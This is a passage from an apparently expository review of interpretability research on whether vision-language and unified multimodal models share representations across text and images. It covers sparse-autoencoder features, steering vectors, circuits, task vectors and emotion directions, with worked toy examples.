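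A retrieval test suggests that the counts miss some of the sharing. For each of 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the researchers used a photograph, the category's name as text and a picture of the written name, then tried to match items across these forms. In several tests at middle layers, matching by cosine similarity between raw activations was correct only 0.4% to 0.7% of the time, where chance is 0.1%. When they described each activation by its regions and its position within them, accuracy was above 27%. Even with this method, LLaVA stayed below 5% when matching photographs to pictures of written names.

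### Features that fire for one modality

Sparse autoencoders give another way to count. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained them on CLIP and three other models that represent pictures and captions in one embedding space. They gave each dictionary feature a modality score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{mean strength on images}}{\text{mean strength on images} + \text{mean strength on text}}$$

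A feature that fires only for images scores 1, one that fires only for text scores 0, and one that fires equally for both scores 0.5. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1. The pattern was stronger when the researchers weighted features by how strongly they fired. Features that responded almost exclusively to one modality accounted for nearly all of the total strength.

Different training runs can produce different SAE dictionaries, so these features could have been accidents of a single run. To check, the researchers trained five SAEs on the same model, each with 4,096 features. On a scale where 1 means identical dictionaries, the average similarity was 0.16 for all features but 0.92 for the 512 most used, which accounted for about 99% of the total strength. The features behind the main result are therefore fairly reproducible.

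Papadimitriou and colleagues next tested whether each feature's direction separated images from text. Many directions barely did, even though most features fired for only one modality. The two results differ because an SAE applies a threshold before a feature fires.

The toy model with the cups shows how this can happen. Its third coordinate is 0 for sentences and 10 for pictures. Suppose an SAE has a "near" feature with direction (1, 0, 0.2), which fires when the product of this direction and the activation exceeds 5. The averages for the four kinds of input give:

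| Input | Average activation | Product | Does the feature fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about near cups | (4, 2, 0) | 4 | No |
| Sentences about far cups | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | No |
| Pictures of near cups | (4, 3, 10) | 6 | Yes |
| Pictures of far cups | (2, 1, 10) | 4 | No |

On these averages, the feature has a modality score of 1. But its direction is about 79 degrees from the coordinate that separates pictures from sentences. Adding it to a sentence about a far cup moves the activation towards the sentences about near cups. Counting when features fire can therefore miss directions that would work in both modalities.

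The count also depends on the type of SAE. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) used a variant based on matching pursuit, a procedure that chooses features one at a time, and found many more features with scores near 0.5 in the same four models. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* found that a few features that respond to both modalities account for all of the alignment between pictures and captions. Removing the features that respond to only one modality closed the modality gap without harming performance.

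*Same Concept, Different Directions*, an ICML 2026 paper, challenges the assumption that a concept's text and image features share a direction. It reports differences between their directions in joint embedding spaces, so a vector for the text feature would be only partly aligned with the image feature.

There is also some evidence that text and images can activate the same features in the layers of a language model that reads image tokens, which differ from embedding spaces. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) compared the most active 1% of SAE features in LLaVA-1.5 for text and images of the same ImageNet category, and found overlap for most of the categories examined. The paper describes this result as preliminary and qualitative.

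### Moving image tokens towards text

Kachko and colleagues also used their regions for steering. Instead of adding a direction, they moved activations part of the way towards the centre of a region:

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)x + \alpha\mu_k$$

They chose 50 text-dominated and 50 vision-dominated regions with concrete labels, and moved the image tokens, the text tokens or both. Whenever they moved image tokens, they used a plain grey input picture, so nothing in it could compete with the new concept.

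A language model rated each output from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either one is low. For each region, the researchers kept the best score from 15 steering strengths. They then reported the median over regions, so the results describe steering at a well-chosen strength.

LLaVA had no mixed regions at layer 8, but moving tokens towards regions dominated by the other modality still had strong effects there. Moving image tokens towards text-dominated regions scored 1.244, almost as high as the 1.307 for moving them towards vision-dominated regions. Moving text tokens towards vision-dominated regions scored 0.921.

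However, these scores are weaker evidence of a shared direction than they seem, because the centre of a region includes whatever distinguishes text from images as well as the concept. The experiment used strengths of up to 80%. In the toy model, moving a picture of a far cup, (2, 1, 10), 80% of the way towards the average sentence about a near cup, (4, 2, 0), gives (3.6, 1.8, 2). This activation resembles "near", but it has also lost most of the coordinate that marked it as a picture, so later layers might process it as text. Adding the text-derived direction (3, 1, 0) would test sharing more strictly, because it would leave the third coordinate at 10.

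One of the baselines is close to this stricter test. It was a difference of means computed from 72 sentences about the concept and 72 neutral ones. For concepts from vision-dominated regions, it scored 0.094 when added to image tokens at layer 8, compared with 0.227 for vectors from a multimodal SAE. At layer 16, it scored 0.413 on text tokens but 0.194 on image tokens for such concepts. The text-derived direction therefore worked less well on image tokens even when the concept was visual.

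Human raters confirmed that moving activations towards centres worked much better than these baselines. Its median score on 80 outputs was 1.64, compared with 0.31 for the SAE vectors and 0.30 for the difference of means. Prompting the model to discuss the concept scored 1.43.

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) tested text-derived directions on image tokens more directly, using the VLM LLaVA-NeXT. They first computed vectors from photographs, by subtracting the average image-token activation for one ImageNet category from the average for another. Steering with these vectors could change what the model described. For example, when they steered a photograph of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, which kept the outdoor setting.

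They then derived vectors from the category names in two ways. One took the vectors that the model's last layer uses to score the names as output words, and the other took the activations that the names produce inside the language model. Neither did better than random vectors when added to image tokens. A bare name probably gives a noisier vector than a set of sentences, but the difference of means in the LENS experiments used many sentences and also did badly.

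These results are weaker evidence for transfer than the small gains that Gan and colleagues sometimes got by adding text-derived vectors to image tokens. But it is easier to make a model attend more to position than to make it treat a hay bale as a pizza.

### Image tokens resemble text too late

Text-derived directions may work badly partly because image tokens come to resemble text only in later layers. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared SAE features from a language model with those from the VLM built on it. The features for text stayed closely aligned at every layer, while those for images diverged in the early layers and aligned later. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also found that image tokens fitted a language model's SAE features poorly at first and well only in the final layers, although the pattern differed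 between language models. Rajaram and colleagues asked people to inspect a sample of LLaVA-NeXT features from five layers. The share of features that raters judged to represent the same concept in text and images rose with layer depth.

By that point, the model may make little use of the image tokens. When Rajaram and colleagues set all of them to zero in an early layer, the descriptions became incoherent, but doing so after layer 12 hardly affected coherence. Coherence alone could miss some remaining influence, since a coherent description can still be wrong about the picture. But steering image tokens also became less effective with depth, and Kachko and colleagues found that it largely failed in the late layers of both their models. LLaVA's 472 mixed regions at layer 29 are therefore at a depth where changing an image token has little effect on the output.

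*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) tested whether earlier alignment would help. Its method, back-patching, runs the model once, records the image tokens at a late layer and inserts them at an earlier layer in a second run. With the best pair of layers for each test, accuracy on visual tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. This closed about 32% of the gap between the models' accuracy on pictures and on equivalent text.

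Back-patching also gives the model extra computation, which might help by itself. To test this, the researchers applied the same procedure to text, where the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. This supports the idea that image tokens are more useful when they resemble text early in the model, though the extra processing may also improve them in other ways.

### Different components with similar functions

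In their main experiment, Nikankin and colleagues compared circuits, the sets of components that a model needs for a task. A component could be an attention head or a single neuron at a particular position. They ranked components by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the smallest set that preserved more than 80% of the model's performance when they replaced all other components' activations with those from a different prompt.

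They did this for five tasks in Qwen2-VL 7B, Pixtral 12B and Gemma 3 12B. Each task had a text version and an image version. One task was counting, for example counting the bananas in a list or in a picture. The others involved arithmetic, the positions of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and sentiment.

On average, the text and image circuits shared 18% of their components. The measure divides the number of shared components by the number in either circuit, so two circuits of 100 components with 30 in common would overlap by 30/170, or about 18%. The researchers also corrected for the overlap between random circuits of the same size. The overlap varied with position:

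- There was almost none at the positions that held the picture or its text equivalent.
- It was 12% at the positions that held the question, although the words of the question were the same in both versions.
- It was 38% at the last position, where the model produces the answer.

The researchers then replaced components of the text circuit with those from the image circuit, and the reverse. Performance hardly changed, whether they replaced the components that process the question or those at the last position. Different components can therefore perform much the same function. A low overlap also does not show that the two circuits use different directions, since two neurons can write along the same direction.

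Swapping the components that processed the picture or its text equivalent reduced performance to the level obtained with random components. This is consistent with the poor transfer of text-derived directions to image tokens, although some failure is unsurprising because image patches and words are different kinds of input and their positions have no natural match.

Layer and position can also explain why interventions at different depths give different results. In *Sparse Circuits of Vision Language Alignment*, Shu and Li trained a Joint Sparse Autoencoder, which breaks image and text activations down into shared features. In LLaVA, they found pairs of image and text neurons that responded together to concepts such as food and animals. Circuits in early layers were necessary for connecting words with visual content, while later circuits were increasingly sufficient to steer the output. If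 the later circuits act mainly at text positions, their influence on the output is compatible with the weak effect of late changes to image tokens.

### Task vectors that transfer from text to images

The clearest example of sharing is the representation of a task. In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) gave VLMs five text examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital ("Greece : Athens"). At the marker between the last question and its answer, the model has to represent what to do next. The researchers copied the activation at this marker, called a task vector, and substituted it for the activation at the corresponding position when the input was only a picture, such as one representing France. If the vector carried the task, the model would answer "Paris".

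The researchers used six tasks, including naming a country's currency, an animal's scientific name and the colour of a food. For each model, they chose the best layer on 30 validation examples per task and then tested on 100 others. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent. "Prompt" means the examples were in the prompt together with the picture, and "vector" means the model received only the picture and the task vector.

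| Model | Text examples, prompt | Text examples, vector | Image examples, prompt | Image examples, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18 | 32 | not tested | not tested |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9 | 31 | 18 | 20 |
| Idefics2 | 18 | 51 | 43 | 31 |

Without any information about the task, accuracy was at most 1%, and giving the most common answer from the examples would have scored 14%. The text vectors even did better than the image vectors. Luo and colleagues suggest that image examples are noisier because the model first has to recognise what they show. The gains varied across tasks. For naming young animals, the text vector raised accuracy over prompting from 13% to 62% in Idefics2 but lowered it from 23% to 18% in LLaVA-1.5.

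A vector from the text-only model on which a VLM was built also worked, with an accuracy of 37% in LLaVA-1.5 and 52% in Idefics2, slightly higher than with the VLMs' own vectors. For the same task, vectors from the text-only models and the VLMs had cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.89, compared with 0.58 for mismatched tasks. This suggests that the VLMs inherited the representation from language training. Inheritance can't be the only explanation, since the effect also appeared in Mantis-Fuyu, whose underlying model was trained on images and text together from the start.

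The position of the task vector helps explain why this method worked when attempts on image tokens failed. The vector sits at the marker, which is a text token whether the examples are words or pictures, so it is never applied to an image token. In the same layer, the task vectors clustered by task, while the activations for the pictures and words did not. The vector also represents an operation, such as naming the capital, and the model still has to recognise the country from the picture. Because the experiment replaces the whole activation, it shows that text and images can produce interchangeable representations of a task, but not that adding a single direction would have the same effect.

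## Emotion directions taken from stories and from faces

Emotion vectors derived from text can steer a model when added to image tokens. Other text-derived vectors had mostly weak effects there, and the task vectors that transferred well acted at a text token. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for six emotions from stories and from pictures. When added to the image tokens of a photographed face, the story vectors changed the model's reading of the face about as much as the picture vectors did, even though the two kinds of vector point in quite different directions.

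### Six emotions from seven sources

The emotions were anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The vision-language models were Qwen3-VL 8B, InternVL3.5 8B and Ministral-3 8B. Three language models, including Qwen3-VL, wrote 1,200 stories per emotion. The prompts asked for a character who feels the emotion, but in the two sets of stories that the researchers checked, fewer than 1% contained the emotion word. The resulting vectors are therefore not simply vectors for words like "angry". The pictures came from two collections of photographed faces, AffectNet and RAF-DB, and from an image generator, which produced portraits and scenes with an emotional atmosphere.

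For each model and source, the researchers recorded activations about two-thirds of the way through the network. They averaged over all the image tokens of a picture, or over the tokens of a story from the 50th onwards, and then over all examples of an emotion $e$ to get a mean $\mu_e$. The vector for the emotion is

$$d_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{e'} \mu_{e'}, \qquad v_e = \frac{d_e - UU^{\top}d_e}{\lVert d_e - UU^{\top}d_e \rVert}.$$

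The first formula subtracts the average of all six emotions, and the second removes background directions and rescales the result to length one. The researchers found the background directions using neutral stories and neutral faces, which differ in topic, lighting or age but supposedly not in emotion. The columns of $U$ are the directions along which these stories and faces vary most, with enough columns to cover half of their variance.

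Suppose neutral faces vary mainly in brightness, along (0, 0, 1), and the photographs of angry people are darker than the others. If $d_e$ for anger is (3, 1, −4), removing the brightness direction leaves (3, 1, 0). This step can't remove a confound that hardly varies among the neutral examples.

### Different directions with similar effects

For the same emotion in the same model, the vectors from text and from images had an average cosine of 0.15 to 0.31, depending on the model and the sources. That is far above chance in 4096 dimensions, but the vectors are still 72 to 81 degrees apart. The difference between text and images may not explain all of this gap, because vectors from different sets of pictures sometimes had low cosines too. In Ministral-3, the cosine between the vectors from AffectNet faces and from generated scenes was 0.30. Vectors from different sets of stories were more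 similar, with cosines of 0.60 to 0.71.

Xing and colleagues tested the vectors on photographs whose emotion the model had already recognised correctly in a separate run. They added a vector to every image token, at half the length of a typical activation, asked "How does this person feel?" and measured how the log-probabilities of the six emotion words changed. The table gives the average changes on AffectNet for the added emotion and, after the slash, for the other five. The story vectors come from Qwen3-VL's stories.

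| Model | Image vector | Story vector | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | +4.96 / −1.43 | +4.77 / −1.09 | +0.19 / +0.24 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | +2.19 / −0.52 | +1.88 / −0.36 | +0.11 / +0.11 |
| Ministral-3 8B | +1.29 / −0.19 | +1.20 / −0.23 | +0.02 / −0.02 |

A rise of 4.96 multiplies a probability by about 140, and a fall of 1.43 cuts it to about a quarter. The 140-fold increase is less dramatic than it looks, because the model had usually given the added emotion a very low probability before steering. In Ministral-3, the probability rose by a factor of less than four. Still, random vectors and vectors at right angles to the emotion vector had almost no effect. Subtracting an emotion vector made its emotion less likely and the others more likely.

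Qwen3-VL's story and image vectors have nearly the same effect, even though their cosine is only 0.25. If only the component along the image vector mattered, the story vectors would act like the image vectors at a quarter of the strength. But at a fifth of the usual strength, the image vectors raised the log-probability by only 1.66, so this component can't easily account for the story vectors' increase of 4.77.

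More likely, both vectors share a part that affects the answer and differ in parts that don't. Suppose only the first of three coordinates influences whether the model answers "sad". A story vector (0.5, 0.87, 0) and an image vector (0.5, 0, 0.87) have a cosine of 0.25, but adding either one changes the first coordinate by 0.5, so they have the same effect on the answer.

The other coordinates could hold the different ways in which stories and faces convey an emotion. The researchers used the model's last layer to convert each vector into word scores. In Ministral-3, the sadness vector from stories gave high scores to "lonely" and "loneliness", while the one from AffectNet faces gave high scores to "tears" and "crying". Loneliness is easier to show in a story than in a close photograph of a face.

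Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers aligned the three models, averaged each emotion's vectors over all models and sources, and took the subspace spanned by the differences between these averages. In Qwen3-VL, the part of a vector inside this subspace steered slightly better than the whole vector, and the rest had very little effect. This suggests that much of each vector is irrelevant to the answer, though the test is somewhat circular because many of the averaged vectors already steer the answer.

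These results are much better than those Rajaram and colleagues got with category names, perhaps partly because each vector here averages over hundreds of stories. The measure is also more sensitive than the one Kachko and colleagues applied to the model's free text, since the probability of one word can change long before the text does.

### What else the vectors change

An emotion vector might change how the model represents the face, or it might only carry the word "angry" from the image tokens to the answer. Several results are relevant to this question, but none settles it.

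After steering, Qwen3-VL went on to describe visual cues that matched the added emotion. This is weak evidence, because a model that has just written "angry" is likely to mention a frown next. On RAF-DB photographs, steering changed 47% of Qwen3-VL's answers about emotion but only 2% of its answers about gender, so the vectors don't disrupt everything the model reads from a face. The comparison would be more informative if the model had been equally sure of both answers before steering, since a confident answer is harder to change.

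The researchers also removed the subspace spanned by the differences between the six vectors. This impaired emotion recognition substantially more than removing a random subspace of the same dimension, which suggests that the model depends on these directions even without steering. However, a random subspace of so few dimensions contains very little of an ordinary activation. A stricter control would remove a subspace that carries as much variance as the emotion subspace.

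In *Emotion Across Speech and Faces*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared voices with faces in three models that accept sound and pictures. They intervened on individual neurons, not on directions. For each of five categories (four emotions and neutral), they selected the 0.5% of neurons that fired most selectively for it, once using recorded speech and once using faces. They then switched off each set while the model did the task in the other modality. The models had to answer with the letter of an option, and the order of the options changed from question to question, which makes it less likely that the intervention simply pushed the model towards an emotion word.

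The table gives the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the category that the neurons belonged to.

| Model | Speech neurons off, judging faces | Face neurons off, judging faces | Face neurons off, judging speech | Speech neurons off, judging speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | −18.1 | −25.8 | −8.5 | −14.9 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −5.3 | −10.3 | −4.1 | −5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | −7.2 | −10.4 | −7.3 | −11.7 |

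Average accuracy on the other categories changed by less than three points, and switching off the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy by at most about one point. Neurons found in one modality therefore affect recognition in the other, though less than neurons found in the same modality. The speech results need some caution because the models recognised only 27% to 37% of the emotions in speech before any intervention, compared with 20% for guessing. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that neurons in late layers may partly represent the category the model is about to choose rather than the emotion in the input.

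Xing and colleagues found one effect that goes beyond naming an emotion. When they asked the model to judge safe or dangerous, adding the anger or fear direction moved the answer towards "dangerous", and adding the happiness direction moved it towards "safe". This effect is on a judgement, but it might also bear on action, because an agent that judges someone dangerous might keep away.

But the model only chose a different word to describe the same picture. It is reasonable to call someone with an angry face "dangerous", so the judgement may follow from the model now reading the face as angry. The model may also associate the words "angry" and "dangerous" with each other. Either way, the result doesn't show whether the vector would change what the model does, such as how close it lets a robot arm come to the person. A practical decision, such as how to rate earthquake damage, would be closer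 to an action.

### Fitting a rotation on five emotions

Story and image vectors can also be related by a rotation, which neither cosines nor steering measures. Suppose the story vectors for happiness, anger and fear are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the image vectors are (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine between the story and image vectors is zero for every emotion, but rotating each story vector 90 degrees counterclockwise gives its image vector. In both sets, the fear vector is 0.6 times the happiness vector plus 0.8 times the anger vector, so a rotation worked out from happiness and anger also predicts the image vector for fear.

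Xing and colleagues tested real vectors in this way, in a procedure they call leave-one-emotion-out alignment:

1. They set one emotion aside, for example fear.
2. They centred the other five story vectors $t_e$ and the other five image vectors $i_e$, so that each set averaged zero. They then found the orthogonal transformation $R$, a rotation that may include a reflection, that minimises $\sum_e \lVert R\,t_e - i_e \rVert^2$.
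3. Five pairs of vectors leave most of a 4096-dimensional rotation undetermined. From all the equally good solutions, they chose the one that changed the space least.
4. They applied $R$ to the story vector for fear and computed its cosine with the image vector for fear.
5. They repeated this for every emotion and averaged the six cosines.
6. They shuffled the emotion labels in one set and ran the whole procedure again, 500 times. A result counted if it was more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

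The transformation must be tested on an emotion left out of the fitting, because with so many dimensions a rotation can make almost any six vectors fit. A transformation fitted on all six pairs gave cosines of 0.89 to 0.98, but it gave 0.86 even when random vectors replaced the image vectors. On the left-out emotion, random vectors scored zero. The sixth vector isn't fully independent of the other five, because it was made by subtracting the average of all six, but this is also true of the shuffled sets.

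For AffectNet and the two sets of generated pictures, the cosine for the held-out emotion was between 0.29 and 0.53, and all 27 comparisons passed the test. For RAF-DB, the cosine was between 0.08 and 0.21, and four of nine comparisons passed. In eight of the nine RAF-DB comparisons, the vectors were less similar with the rotation than without it.

The emotion vectors from RAF-DB seem to relate to one another differently from those from AffectNet. In all three models, RAF-DB's disgust vector was closer to happiness, and its fear vector closer to anger, than in AffectNet. Of the 50 RAF-DB test photographs most similar to Qwen3-VL's disgust vector, 8% were labeled "disgust", 46% "happiness" and 44% "neutral". On AffectNet, 80% had the right label. RAF-DB supplied at most 500 photographs per emotion, against 3,000 from AffectNet, but this is probably not the cause, because random AffectNet subsets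 of 377 photographs per emotion matched the relations between emotions in one set of stories about as well as the full collection did.

The relations between emotions depended more on the source than on the model. The researchers ranked the 15 distances between pairs of emotions and correlated the rankings. The median correlation was 0.95 between models using the same source, and 0.66 between sources within the same model. A test with a single set of faces could therefore easily have given a misleading answer about text and images in general.

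### Three findings that can come apart

Two vectors for the same emotion can have the same direction, the same relations to other emotions or the same causal effect. The experiments include cases in which these differ:

| Vectors compared | Cosine before alignment | Cosine for the emotion set aside | Effect of the transferred vector | Effect of the model's own image vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
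| Stories and AffectNet faces in Qwen3-VL | 0.25 | 0.43 (passes) | +4.77 | +4.96 |
| Stories and RAF-DB faces in Ministral-3 | 0.19 | 0.17 (fails) | +1.33 | +1.25 |
| AffectNet faces in Ministral-3 and in Qwen3-VL | 0.00 | 0.30 (passes) | +0.04 | +4.96 |

The second comparison shows a similar effect but no clear evidence of similar relations. The third shows similar relations but no useful effect, because Ministral-3's vectors do almost nothing when added unchanged to Qwen3-VL. The effect matters most for deciding whether a text-derived direction works on image tokens, and here it does work. But it would be misleading to say that text and images share a single emotion direction, since the vectors are more than 70 degrees apart.

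A suitable rotation can restore the effect that is lost when emotion vectors are moved between models. The researchers gave both models the same 3,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet and fitted a rotation from one model's activations to the other's, without using the emotion vectors or their labels. After this rotation, Ministral-3's image vectors had a cosine of 0.47 with Qwen3-VL's and raised the added emotion by 3.33. Ministral-3's story vectors raised it by 3.01, even though the rotation was fitted only on photographs. This suggests that much of the difference between the models is in their coordinates.

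### Steering between models trained separately

These VLMs had all learned from text and images together. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, paired language models with image classifiers that had never received any text and had learned only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. The hypothesis in the title is that models trained on different kinds of data converge on a common representation of the world.

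Their vectors are not differences of means. For each word or category $t$, they computed

$$v_t = J^{\top} u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the vector that the model's last layer uses to score $t$, and $J$ is a matrix of derivatives, averaged over many inputs, that gives the effect of a small change at an earlier layer on the final activation. The result is the direction that raises the score for $t$ most for a small step of a given size. In the example with the two sadness vectors, it would be the first coordinate alone, the only one that affects the answer.

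The researchers paired each of 23 language models with each of 19 classifiers, making 437 pairs. For each pair, they fitted one rotation on nearly 600 category names and tested it on 120 others. Adding a language model's rotated vector to every patch of a photograph raised the intended category's score by 3.10 relative to the other categories, which multiplies its odds by about 20. In the opposite direction, a classifier's vector raised the intended word's score in a language model by 3.11. Every pair showed a positive effect in both directions, and rotations fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect.

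The transfer achieved only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own vector, and 20% of the effect of the language model's own. About two-thirds of the rise in the classifiers also went to closely related categories, so a vector for one breed of dog might mainly favour dogs in general. The intended category rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance.

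Some of the correspondence also comes from the method itself. The classifiers never saw a category name, but the experimenters fitted the rotation using hundreds of category names matched with words. The vectors also describe how a model's outputs respond to small changes, so they need not be the directions along which it represents its inputs. Some vision models without an output trained to name things had activations that matched those of language models, but their vectors apparently did not match. The results are therefore better evidence that separately trained models organise their outputs similarly than that they represent their inputs similarly.

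Murphy and Brostow tested perception more directly in Qwen3-VL 2B. They took vectors such as "elephant" minus "dog" from four language models, three of them trained only on text, and rotated them into Qwen3-VL's visual encoder. They then showed it a picture made of two side-by-side photographs of the same kind of object, such as two dogs, and added the vector to the patches of one half. Qwen3-VL reported the new object only in that half in 92% of tests, whereas a general push towards the word "elephant" would have affected both halves. But the vectors also made the model name the new object in 26% of tests on a plain grey picture, so part of the effect doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

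## Models that generate both text and images

VLMs output only text, so the vectors in the earlier experiments could affect only text. These include the text-derived vectors that Gan and colleagues used to improve answers about pictures, and the emotion vectors that changed how a VLM interpreted a face. With a unified multimodal model, an experimenter can add the same vector when the model generates text and when it generates images.

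In an experiment that Zeng and colleagues published in October 2026, steering vectors transferred between text and images in both directions, though better from text to images. Earlier studies of models that generate both had mostly found that text and image generation are separate inside the model. Differences in models and methods explain some of the disagreement.

### Steering the same model as it writes and as it draws

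The three models were UniAR (8 billion parameters), Emu3.5 (34 billion) and Liquid (7 billion). Each generates images the same way it generates text, by predicting one token after another, and uses the same weights for both. UniAR's image tokens come from a visual encoder aligned with language, while those of Emu3.5 and Liquid are used to reconstruct pixels.

For each of eight concepts, the researchers made 100 pairs of sentences and 100 pairs of pictures. The two sentences in a pair differed only in the last word, and the text vector came from the activations at that word. To make the picture pairs, they used an image-editing model to produce two versions of each of 100 generated scenes, for example one where a person looks happy and one where the same person looks sad. They instructed the model to leave the pose, clothing and background unchanged. The image vector came from the activations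 averaged over all image tokens.

Each vector comes from either text or image output and can steer either kind, which gives four combinations. A "native" vector steers the kind of output it came from, and a transferred vector steers the other kind. The researchers added the vectors to every token the model generated and, when the output was text, also to the prompt words that named the subject. They did this in an early, middle or late range of four consecutive layers, or eight in Emu3.5, which has about twice as many layers.

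Each concept had 20 prompts. For images, each prompt described a scene that was neutral on the concept. For text, each prompt was an instruction to describe a day in the city and include the subject of the scene, such as "a parked car". The text prompts also stated that there was no picture and that the model should write from imagination, so the text results concern the model's writing rather than its perception.

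Another model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, judged the outputs. It received the steered and unsteered outputs for the same prompt in random order, and was randomly asked either which was happier or which was sadder. The steered output scored 1 if the judge's answer matched the direction of steering and 0 if the judge chose wrongly or called a tie.

On 320 pairs of outputs, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters at a Cohen's κ of 0.62. κ measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. For example, if chance alone would produce 40% agreement, a κ of 0.62 means the judge agreed with the majority on about 77% of pairs. This is good enough for averages over many outputs, but small differences between concepts could easily be due to the judge's errors.

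### How recovery can exceed 1

The average score over the 20 prompts is the concept rate at one steering strength. The researchers used ten strengths for each vector, five in each direction, and summarised the results by the area under the curve (AUC) of concept rate against strength. They scaled it so that 1 means the judge recognised the concept in every output at every strength. Recovery compares a transferred vector with the native one:

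$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{AUC of the transferred vector}}{\text{AUC of the native vector}}$$

A recovery of 1 means that the transferred vector steers as well as the native one, but recovery can also be high because the native vector is weak. Suppose the image vector in model A scores 0.80 on images and the text vector scores 0.68, so recovery is 0.68/0.80 = 0.85. In model B, the image vector scores 0.40 and the text vector scores 0.48, so recovery is 0.48/0.40 = 1.20. Model B has the higher recovery, but the text vector steers images better in model A.

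The real models differ in much the same way. At the middle layers, image vectors had an average AUC on images of 0.83 in UniAR, 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. The average recovery of the text vectors there was 0.84, 1.23 and 1.29, respectively. Multiplying the two averages for each model suggests that the text vectors had an AUC of about 0.70 in UniAR and 0.55 in the other two. These estimates are rough, because average recovery is an average of ratios, but they rank UniAR highest, whereas recovery ranks it lowest. Zeng and colleagues also attribute the recovery values above 1 mostly to weak image vectors.

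The transferred vectors were also tested over a wider range of strengths. In Emu3.5, the researchers steered images with text vectors at strengths of up to 5 and with image vectors at up to 1.5, because the images broke down at different strengths. Recovery therefore compares the vectors over their own usable ranges and does not measure which is stronger at equal length.

### Results for the eight concepts

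The table gives recovery for each concept, averaged over the three models and the three ranges of layers.

| Concept | Text vectors on images | Image vectors on text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (sad or happy) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Age (young or old) | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Cleanness (clean or dirty) | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Chaos (peaceful or chaotic) | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Size (small or large) | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Depth (far or near) | 0.93 | 0.82 |
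| Position (left or right) | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Colour (blue or red) | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Overall average | 1.04 | 0.68 |

The overall averages are higher than the plain averages of the eight rows, which are 0.94 and 0.62, because the researchers left out every case in which the native vector scored below 0.2. Dividing by such a small number gives a ratio that means little. Most of the excluded cases concerned left and right. The failure of left and right to transfer is therefore weak evidence that text and images keep separate directions for position, since in most cases there was hardly a working direction to transfer. The method is also poorly suited to position, because adding the same vector to every image token has no obvious way of making the model draw something on one side.

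Recovery for emotion varied widely between layers, although the average in the table looks perfectly even. Image vectors for emotion had a recovery on text of 0.87 to 1.14 in UniAR, depending on the layers. Their recovery rose from 0.59 in the early layers to 1.59 in the late ones in Emu3.5, and from 0.48 to 1.35 in Liquid. Most concepts followed the same pattern. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, image vectors had an average recovery on text of 0.37 to 0.59 at the early and middle layers, and about 0.9 at the late layers. They did well at all layers only in UniAR, with averages of 0.74 to 0.96.

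Size has the most lopsided result, and a second measure casts doubt on its high figure for images. This measure uses DreamSim, a learned measure of visual similarity, to compare each steered picture with two edited versions of the unsteered one, one for each end of the concept. A score of 50 means the steered picture is equally similar to both, and 100 means it matches the positive version. In UniAR, the scores rose with steering strength for most concepts, but not for size when the vector came from text. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, steering moved the scores by only a few points. The judge may have detected changes in size that DreamSim misses, or it may have scored the images too high.

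The main results also lack a control with random vectors of the same length. A judge that guessed and never called a tie would score 0.5 on outputs unrelated to the concept, so the baseline might be above zero. The transferred vectors for left and right are some evidence against this, since they also had length one and scored close to zero. But random damage can make a picture look dirtier or more chaotic without moving anything to the left, so a random vector might score higher on those concepts than on left and right.

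Steering also degraded the output, text more than images. The concept was most visible in the text at about 40% of the strength range, where fluency had fallen to about three quarters of its normal level. Fluency collapsed at higher strengths. In images, the concept rate had passed 90% of its maximum at 60% of the range, and the images were still about 90% as coherent as unsteered ones.

### Formal language and blurred pictures

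Sentences and pictures can both express happiness, so the expected effect of a transferred happiness vector is clear. Zeng and colleagues also tried vectors for properties that strictly belong to one medium. They ran these experiments only on UniAR and judged most of the results by inspection.

A formality vector derived from pairs such as "I need to go" and "I gotta go" could reduce the number of contractions in UniAR's messages to a friend from 49 to none over twenty prompts. In images UniAR generated with the same vector, people wore suits, laundry was neatly stacked and dress shoes replaced ordinary shoes, although neither the sentence pairs nor the prompts mentioned clothes.

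Another vector came from English sentences and their French translations. In images, it produced mansard roofs, vintage cars and posters with invented French-looking words. It also made people look more feminine, which was unintended. Scenes that the prompt placed in East Asia stayed East Asian at every steering strength, so the vector only affected details the prompt didn't specify. A vector for Chinese mostly added lettering.

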